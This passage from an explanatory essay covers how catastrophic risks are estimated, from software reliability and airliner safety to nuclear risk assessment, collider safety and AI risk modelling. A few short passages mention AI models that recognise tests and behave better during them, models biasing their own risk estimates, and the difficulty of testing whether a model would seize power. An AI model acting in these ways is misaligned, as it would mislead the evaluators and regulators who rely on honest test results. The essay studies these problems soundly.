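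One success would refute the idea that the program always fails, but it might still have a rarer fault. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst-case chance that a program will handle its next demands after a given number of successes. Their formula gives these results for an assessor who is 50% sure that a program is perfect and has no other beliefs about it:

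| Length of the next run, compared with the clean record so far | Worst-case chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| The same length | 83% |
| One tenth | 97% |
| One hundredth | 99.7% |

The worst fault is rare enough not to have caused a failure yet, but common enough to cause one soon. The figures depend heavily on how confident the assessor is that the program is perfect, and that confidence has to come from something other than the operating record. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the 83% falls to 48%.

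A company can use this by expanding in stages that are short compared with its existing record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a method for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". A small early deployment limits the damage if the cars are less safe than the company thinks, and if they drive safely, the company can justify a larger deployment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports an argument that some version of bootstrapping is unavoidable, because any claim of high safety at launch has a real chance of being wrong. Bootstrapping is useful when the company can survive the first failure and learn from it. If the first failure is the catastrophe, slow expansion delays the discovery of a hidden fault but doesn't make it less harmful, unless smaller faults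 provide a warning first.

### How airliners became safe anyway

The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. That is roughly one accident from any cause, including weather and pilot error, per 11 million flight hours. If each of the 100 failures in Rushby's example happened once in a billion hours, together they would cause about one accident per 10 million hours. Airliners therefore seem to have become about as safe as regulators wanted, although no test could have shown this in advance.

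The sociologist John Downer tries to explain this in his book *Rational Accidents*. He thinks that tests and calculations can't establish such extreme reliability, and that the industry learned to build safe aircraft mainly by flying them. Airliners make so many flights that even rare flaws eventually cause accidents. Investigators study each crash closely, and manufacturers correct the flaws the investigators find. Manufacturers also change designs slowly, so the lessons from an old aircraft still apply to a new one.

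One of Downer's examples is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had good reasons to think a crack in the fuselage would open a small flap and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up. The crew landed the aircraft. Downer calls this a rational accident because it resulted from a reasonable but false belief, and it taught engineers something their tests had not.

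He argues that nuclear reactors can't become safe in the same way as aircraft. The world has a little over 400 reactors, which together run for less than 4 million hours a year, while aircraft fly about 80 million. Reactors also differ more from one another than aircraft do, and people would not accept the number of serious accidents needed to learn as much as aviation did.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar route to safety, in which engineers make a series of small improvements and leave each in service long enough to collect a convincing record. They warned that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that can't bear it. In some large programs, a fix eventually becomes as likely to make the program worse as to improve it.

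Even modest changes to a trusted design can be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX revised a 1960s design, but its new flight-control software could act on a faulty reading from one sensor, which led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Larger changes have sometimes worked. Airbus gave the A320 computerised flight controls in the 1980s, and after several early crashes the type built up a good safety record. Better engines, navigation and pilot training also made aviation safer, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from keeping designs stable.

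Downer's conclusion about reactors can also be disputed. Reactor operators can learn from small failures, which are much more common than major accidents, and because there are far fewer reactors than aircraft, society could tolerate a higher failure rate per reactor. These objections make it less certain that reactors can't become safe enough, but they don't show that anyone could have established the airliners' safety before those aircraft had flown for decades.

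AI developers can learn from extensive use of their systems and can investigate incidents. But their designs change quickly, and after the worst accident nobody could investigate the cause and fix the next model.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that its future use resembles the test, and that its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. Daniels and Tudor argue that even ordinary software often violates the first two assumptions. A program that mishandles 29 February could run perfectly for four years and fail the next day, and one with a counter that overflows could work 65,535 times and fail on the following attempt. They also argue that a million copies running for an hour each don't provide the same evidence as one copy running for a million hours, since the short runs can't reveal a fault that takes two hours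 to develop.

Defenders of failure statistics reply that the circumstances that trigger a fault arise unpredictably, so it still makes sense to give software a failure rate. This reasoning works for a fault triggered by an unusual input, but not for one triggered by the date.

With AI models, the first assumption fails every few months, when the developer releases a replacement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes ways to count the record from before a change as evidence, provided that the change was an improvement. Engineers might be able to defend that claim for an update to a car. But a new AI model can usually do more than the old one, which can make it more dangerous even if its developer has fixed every known fault. The assessor can't assume that the new model is at least as safe as the old one, because that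 is what the assessment needs to establish.

The second assumption fails when people use models in new ways. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a chatbot and none leads to a catastrophe. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per billion conversations of the same kind. That bound doesn't apply once the same model can operate computers for days without supervision. A claim that a model wouldn't seize power if it could is even harder to test, because only occasions when it could seize power count as trials. If the billion conversations include no such occasion, the number of trials is zero.

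The third assumption is reasonable for brakes, because they can't detect whether they are being tested. An AI model may be able to detect a test and may behave better during it, so a clean record in tests may not carry over to real use.

The trials may not be independent either, since every copy of a model shares the same faults. Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can have a large effect on conservative estimates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long enough clean record can reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. This can happen when the assessor can't rule out that successes come in streaks, because a system just short of the required standard could then also produce a very long clean record.

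### What finite observation can certify

Several papers from 2026 try to prove that no amount of testing can show that an AI system is aligned. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) defines three properties people would want in a verification method: it never approves a misaligned system, never rejects an aligned one, and finishes in a reasonable time. Agarwal argues that no method can have all three if alignment means behaving well on an unlimited range of inputs.

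The argument is partly about computing power, because checking every possible behaviour of a large neural network can take impossibly long. It is also about evidence, because a tester can try only a finite number of inputs. Suppose that for any such set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them, but only one is aligned. The tester has to give both the same verdict, so the method either approves a misaligned system or rejects an aligned one.

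Agarwal illustrates this with a system that answers "1" when a number between 0 and 1 is above a hidden threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is 0.05 or less. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on numbers between those two, so a tester who tries nothing in that range can't distinguish them. In general, n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

The proof shows less than it first appears to. It assumes that the two indistinguishable systems exist, which is already most of the conclusion. In the example, a tester who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can try 0.05 itself and settle almost every case with one test. Nobody knows where the equivalent boundary lies in a language model, so the difficulty is real, but the theorem doesn't show how often testers would miss a dangerous system. Agarwal accepts that existing tools can certify some properties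 over limited ranges of inputs. Großmann (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, but also notes that these worst-case results don't make every restricted case hard.

Some definitions of alignment make it impossible to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a system as misaligned if it commits a single violation on any input, tested or not. Few people would meet that standard. A weaker goal is to bound how often a system misbehaves, which random testing can do for the kinds of input it samples.

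*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a problem that affects the weaker goal too. Test results can verify a claim about a model only if no rival claim predicts the same results. If a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only during tests would give the same answers, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every test, and a million tests are no better than ten at telling the two apart. Testers therefore need different tests as well as more of them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. According to the paper, the 0.1% of cases that a system failed are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

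### When nobody would survive to see a failure

When the catastrophe is extinction, only survivors can examine the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people will underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented them from existing.

Imagine 1,000 planets, half of which have been hit by a huge asteroid. Suppose that intelligent life appears on every planet that escapes, but on only one in ten of those hit. That leaves 500 inhabited planets without an impact and 50 with one. Only 9% of the inhabited planets have an impact in their geological record, so scientists who took this as the true frequency would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If an impact always prevented intelligent life, no scientist would find evidence of one on their own planet, however common impacts were. The anthropic shadow is the part of history that observers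 can't see for this reason.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our past record doesn't bias our estimates of extinction risk, even though we could not have observed our own extinction. Every inhabited planet has a record without an impact that wiped out all life, however common such impacts are. But its inhabitants also know that they exist, which is more likely if such impacts are rare, and taking this into account cancels the supposed bias.

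A similar model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose 1,000 worlds have a 1% risk of extinction each year, and another 1,000 have a 10% risk. After ten years, about 904 of the safer worlds and 349 of the more dangerous ones are still inhabited. An inhabitant who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should think the safer kind 2.6 times as likely. Ten years without a disaster that would leave witnesses give the same ratio. Someone who takes their own survival for granted gets a ratio of 1, because every survivor in both groups sees a record without extinction.

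The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the first calculation. A prisoner whose executioners all miss could not have observed anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Some philosophers think that an observer's existence calls for special rules of reasoning, such as treating oneself as a random sample of all observers. The researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2023 that even this rule does not support the anthropic shadow. If the risk were high, most observers would live early in history, so finding oneself late in history is evidence that the risk is low. The critics of the anthropic shadow seem to have the better argument, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

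The answer matters most when the record is long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from humanity's survival for about 200,000 years that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year. They thought survivor bias was unlikely to change this estimate much. The dispute matters much less for AI because, even if the critics are right, the record is too short to be strong evidence. The years before anyone built an AI capable of causing extinction don't count towards it.

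## Calculations made before the event

Nobody had exploded a nuclear bomb before July 1945, so the physicists who built the first one had no earlier explosions to examine. They had to calculate whether theirs would set the atmosphere on fire.

### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more energy, which might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, took a train to Chicago to discuss the danger with a senior colleague, Arthur Compton. They concluded that they would need further experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at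 Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure required. But before the first nuclear test, nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a secret report in 1946. Hot air would gain energy from fusion and lose it as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it. Fusion can spread through the air only if the gains exceed the losses. Since they didn't know the true rate of fusion, they assumed a very high one, in which nuclei fused whenever they touched. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrow only at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. The explosions heated the air to only a few million degrees.

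In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the missing fusion rate. They found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed, so the assumption had erred on the side of caution, as Teller's group had intended. The report also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, which a cautious rate couldn't rule out, and recommended further work.

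The report gave no figure for the chance of disaster, but Compton apparently did. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number and that it was far too large. The physicists had a good argument that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, but they couldn't use it to work out how likely the argument was to be wrong.

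### Castle Bravo

Less than nine years after the first test, designers at the same laboratory underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Their best guess was 6 megatons, and Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their estimated range as 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

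The usual explanation is that the designers left a reaction out of their calculations. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had allowed for neutrons turning lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they expected lithium-7 to do almost nothing. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 too, which produces more tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Lithium-6 made up only 40% of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, so most of the lithium was the form the designers had neglected.

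Measurements of the reaction were poor. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, found that physicists took little interest in its details until 1953. One of the first peer-reviewed papers on the subject appeared on the day of the test, and its estimate for one way of making tritium from lithium-7 was about a seventh of the modern value.

Teller's group and the designers of Castle Bravo each lacked a measurement they needed. Teller's group assumed that the unmeasured reaction was as dangerous as it could plausibly be, while the Castle Bravo designers assumed that theirs was negligible and left it out. Their predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons therefore allowed for uncertainty only about the reactions they had included.

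### Adding the risk that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo to show how a model can fail even when physicists understand the underlying theory and have strong reasons to get the answer right. The theory itself can also be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. A calculation can also contain a mistake, such as the mismatch between imperial and metric units that caused NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999.

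They combine these possibilities in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds slightly less than one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so refining the original calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

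Safety arguments of this kind may fail more often than one time in a thousand. A statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The share of flawed papers would be higher still, because many are never retracted, although physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

The formula's third number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is much harder to justify because many flaws don't make a catastrophe likely. For example, the Oak Ridge measurements corrected the 1946 report but made ignition look even less plausible. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, but they think anyone who uses a tiny one should have to argue for it.

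They also answer the objection that uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it. This is true of a risk of 50%, but a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism for either outcome, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

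"Probing the Improbable" also applies its method to its own argument. If there is only a 10% chance that the paper is right to raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

### Collisions that had already happened

Physicists faced a similar problem when they built large particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelet matter. A third fear was that a collision might push empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

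Physicists could partly answer these fears with observations of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would expect to see the results. In 2008 a safety review by CERN, the European laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), estimated that cosmic-ray collisions on the Earth alone had been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC research programmes.

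If 100,000 trials pass without a disaster, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about three in 100,000 on the risk that the next trial causes one. That bound is far too high when a disaster could kill everyone alive, so physicists also counted the collisions on all visible stars, because those collisions are many times more numerous.

Natural collisions also differ from those in a collider in how fast the debris moves. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary nucleus throws the debris forward at great speed, so a dangerous particle might pass through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and may leave such a particle almost at rest. In a 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, physicists therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Galactic magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced there, and forming stars would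 absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy those stars in explosions that astronomers could count. The physicists concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

The argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to exclude.

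In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that survivor bias might undermine the use of the Earth's survival as evidence. Bostrom and others later named this bias the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it using the Earth's age. If planets often exploded, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Philosophers who reject the anthropic shadow might say that the original argument needed no correction.

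Kent also complained that physicists misread their own results. One group said that upper bounds as high as one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the phrase after he criticised it. Another derived a bound of two in 100 million for ten years of operation and said that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe. Over that period, the bound would allow an average of one catastrophe. An upper bound isn't an estimate, and the true risk could be zero, but Kent argued that a bound has to be very low before it is reassuring by itself. With six billion people alive, a bound of two in 100 million still allows an expected 120 deaths.

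The safety argument about black holes at the LHC was stronger because three lines of reasoning would all have to fail before there was any danger. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano began by arguing that several physical theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them without coming to harm. If the black holes were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

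Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should handle such cases, reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10^(−40) at a conference. Nobody can be that confident in any argument. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that all three arguments were wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if they were, the risk would still be one in a trillion, or 10^(−12).

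Ord and colleagues wanted more safety work before the LHC started. They calculated that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the risk of killing all 6.5 billion people alive would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. Many physicists would probably answer that a flaw in the argument would still give no particular reason to expect a disaster, and the cosmic-ray evidence supports them. CERN began colliding particles in the LHC in 2009 and no disaster followed, but someone who thought the risk was one in a million would also have expected that.

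### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor accident is harder to study with a single physical argument because it can begin in many ways and involve thousands of parts. But engineers have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. In probabilistic risk assessment, they combine these records to estimate the probability of an accident that may never have happened.

Engineers draw an event tree to show what could follow an initial problem. Suppose that a reactor loses power from the grid once every 20 years. Emergency generators should then run the cooling pumps. If they fail, operators have a few hours to restore cooling before the fuel overheats and suffers core damage. With invented numbers, the tree has three endings:

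| Emergency power | Cooling restored in time | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (99.9%) | Not needed | Safe | 0.05 × 0.999 ≈ 0.05 |
| Fails (0.1%) | Yes (90%) | Safe | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.000045 |
| Fails (0.1%) | No (10%) | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 |

The calculated frequency of core damage from this cause is therefore one in 200,000 per year. A full assessment adds up the results of many such trees.

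The 0.1% for emergency power comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works back to its causes. Suppose the plant has two generators, each with a 3% chance of failing when needed. Emergency power fails if both generators fail or if the switchgear that connects them fails. If the generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. Adding the switchgear's 0.01% chance of failure gives 0.1%.

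The result depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. A single flood, batch of bad fuel or maintenance error could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then about 0.3% from shared causes and 0.07% from separate ones. Including the switchgear, emergency power now fails 0.38% of the time instead of 0.1%, and core damage becomes nearly four times as likely. A third generator would help little, because the shared cause would probably disable it too.

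### The WASH-1400 study and the Lewis review

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the study the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Rasmussen's team analysed two American reactors in detail and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

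The study also changed engineers' view of which accidents mattered. Regulators had worried most about the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. This finding could be useful even to readers who didn't trust the overall figure.

Most people read only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It said that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to cause an accident that killed 1,000 people. It also suggested that the study's probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five.

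Critics attacked these claims, and the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group, which reported in 1978, considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted regulators to use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty.

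One of the reviewers' reasons was that some of the data on component failures were thin. Another was that nobody could predict well how operators would behave in an emergency, when they might make things worse or find a solution no engineer had planned. The study was also so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it, and its summary didn't fairly represent the contents.

The reviewers also criticized the treatment of common-cause failures. Where the team lacked data, it often calculated the probability of a joint failure twice, first assuming that the failures were independent and then that they always happened together, and took the geometric mean (the square root of the product). For the two generators above, the two probabilities are 0.09% and 3%, so the geometric mean is about 0.5%. That may be a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on evidence about how often generators fail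 together.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, a small leak and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Calculated and observed meltdowns

By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. A rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years would have produced an average of 0.7 meltdowns over that period. One reactor had partly melted at Three Mile Island, one had exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and three had melted at Fukushima. Later studies of individual plants often calculated frequencies even lower than one per 20,000 reactor-years.

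How badly this contradicts the calculation depends on what counts as an accident. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least that many if the figure in WASH-1400 had been correct for every reactor in the world:

| What to count | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each damaged reactor | 5 | 2,900 | 0.1% |
| Each site once | 3 | 4,800 | 4% |
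| Each site once, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 7,250 | 16% |

The first row treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, although one tsunami caused them all, a mistake the second row corrects. The third reflects the argument that Chernobyl is weak evidence about other reactors, because its Soviet design was unusually unstable and lacked the strong containment building that most Western reactors have. Broader counts, which include partial melting in small early power reactors, reach about a dozen.

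Published estimates of how often major nuclear accidents happen differ partly because they define a major accident differently. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors, but not Three Mile Island, which released little radiation. That gave one major accident per 3,625 reactor-years. They rounded this to one per 5,000 and estimated that the world should expect such an accident every 10 to 20 years. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, ranked accidents by cost and estimated that one as expensive as Fukushima would happen every 60 to 150 years.

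In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), the physicist Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods to compare the record of nuclear accidents with the industry's calculations of their frequency. He concluded that the record rules out the calculations with very high confidence, even if safety standards have varied over time and between regions.

Defenders of the calculations reply that each one is for a particular plant, so a figure for a modern American reactor does not apply to Chernobyl. Operators have also improved their plants after every major accident. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque gave more weight to recent years for this reason. Even so, they found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year about tenfold.

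It is reasonable to give an accident less weight once engineers have fixed its cause, but removing every accident for this reason would always leave a clean record, whatever the true risk. The actual record casts doubt on a claimed worldwide rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. It can't directly test the much lower rates that designers give for new reactors, because those reactors haven't run for long enough.

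### Accidents that nobody listed

A risk assessment adds up the probabilities of the accidents its engineers thought of, so it gives every other accident a probability of zero. At Fukushima, the operator's assessments dealt mainly with failures that began inside the plant. The operator had prepared the site for a tsunami about 6 metres high, and the one that hit was about 14. It flooded generators and electrical equipment, leaving only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators working.

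In the example above, core damage from a power cut had a frequency of one in 200,000 per year. Suppose the engineers had left out flooding from the sea, and that a wave large enough to flood the plant came once every 1,000 years and caused core damage half the time. The true frequency of core damage would then be about one in 2,000 per year, a hundred times higher. The engineers would not find this mistake by collecting better data on generators.

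Chernobyl is an example of another kind of omission. In February 1986 the magazine *Soviet Life* quoted a Ukrainian minister as saying that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. Two months later, operators disabled several safety systems to carry out a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods probably increased the reaction for the first few seconds because of a flaw in their design. An event tree normally has one branch in which an emergency shutdown works and another in which it fails. An engineer would have had to know about the flaw to add a branch in which the shutdown made things worse.

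### Applying these methods to AI

Advanced AI has had no natural safety test comparable to cosmic rays, and there is no long record of how its parts fail. Some researchers still want to calculate its risks, partly because regulators have begun to ask for this. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but the code doesn't define the term.

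In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues replace the search for failed components with a systematic list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the features that would allow them. Because failure data are lacking, they place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability.

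*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) stays closer to the nuclear method. It takes a scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage it does. The figures for attacks without AI come from historical data. Experts then use an AI model's scores on standard tests to judge how much its help would change each figure. A computer draws random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the expected annual damage. A companion paper led by Steve Barrett applied this method to cyberattacks and found that AI increased the risk across the types studied. In some cases AI made attackers more capable, and in others it let them launch more attacks or made it easier for beginners to start.

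*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and others, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit at which a developer should pause or a regulator should demand an audit. The network can include defences as well as attacks. But it can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other, and the number of probabilities it needs can grow exponentially as it gets larger.

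*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why none of this is yet a reliable method. Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts give an AI a 30% chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it manages all five is about 0.2%. If an AI that can do one step can do them all, the chance is 30%. This is the common-cause problem again, but with less data to work from. Experts would also have to estimate how the uncertain quantities in a model are related, and a model with ten of them has 45 pairs that might be.

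Omitted scenarios are also a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. A reactor has a limited number of parts and one main job, while people can use the same AI model to write software, run experiments or manipulate others. The workshop participants thought that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough. Unlike a reactor's pumps, attackers and possibly AI systems themselves might also search for the failures that engineers forgot.

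The inputs to these calculations are weak too. A test score measures what a model can do but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Reports of cyberattacks rarely record whether the attackers used AI, and as more of them do, researchers will find it harder to learn what attacks would look like without it. Few experts understand both AI and the relevant danger, so some teams have asked language models to answer in their place. The models' answers may be consistent, but the models are estimating the danger of systems like themselves, and a model that recognises the purpose of the questions might bias its answers.

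Even a detailed risk model soon goes out of date, because developers release new AI systems and defenders change their methods. Jackson and colleagues suggest revising it when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, instead of waiting for a fixed date. They doubt that the field has enough money and people to keep up.

The main obstacle is that nobody can check the final figure against real catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some beginners access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a hacking exercise than beginners without it. The result could test the estimate for one step of an attack, much as data on generators can test one branch of a fault tree. Researchers can also vary the uncertain inputs to see which ones change the result most,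 though this doesn't show that the model is accurate.

Another suggestion is to build several models and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most, and that may be all a developer needs to know. As with the three arguments about black holes, matching results are most valuable when the models would fail for different reasons. Such models may be hard to get in a field this small, because the same researchers worked on several of the main papers and their models could easily omit the same scenario.

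## How nuclear regulators measure precursors

Analysts can compare a risk model with the smaller events that come before a catastrophe, even when nobody can check it against catastrophes themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactors since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take an actual event at a plant, such as a power cut or a broken pump, and calculate how likely it was to lead to core damage.

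The programme has two origins, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). In 1978 the Lewis review recommended that engineers analyse precursors with the methods they used for imagined accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, an inquiry called on the NRC and the industry to study operating experience systematically. A similar failure had happened in Ohio eighteen months before the accident, but nobody had passed its lessons on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

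### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was running at 9% of full power when a false signal reduced the water supply to one of its steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened nine times in quick succession to release it, then stuck open. An early NRC study recorded that a relay was missing from the valve's control circuit.

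The reactor was now losing water, and emergency pumps started replacing it, but the operators cut them back because of a misleading gauge. The gauge showed the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, and operators normally used it to judge whether the whole system was full. But with the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, water rose into the tank while the rest of the system lost water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the operators closed a second valve behind it and stopped the leak. The incident had no serious consequences.

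The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor, had looked into the incident. Neither told other power companies how operators should respond to one like it.

Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had tried to pass on the warning. According to Devanney's critical account, *A Little Background*, Joe Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the company tell its customers. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn proposed a rule that operators leave the emergency pumps on until pressure and temperature were back to normal or other pumps had reliably taken over. But a different department wrote the procedures and trained the operators, and its staff worried about overfilling the cooling system. The company still hadn't settled the question a year later. Devanney adds that the owner of Davis-Besse had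 no interest in publicising the incident and made only a small change to its own emergency procedures.

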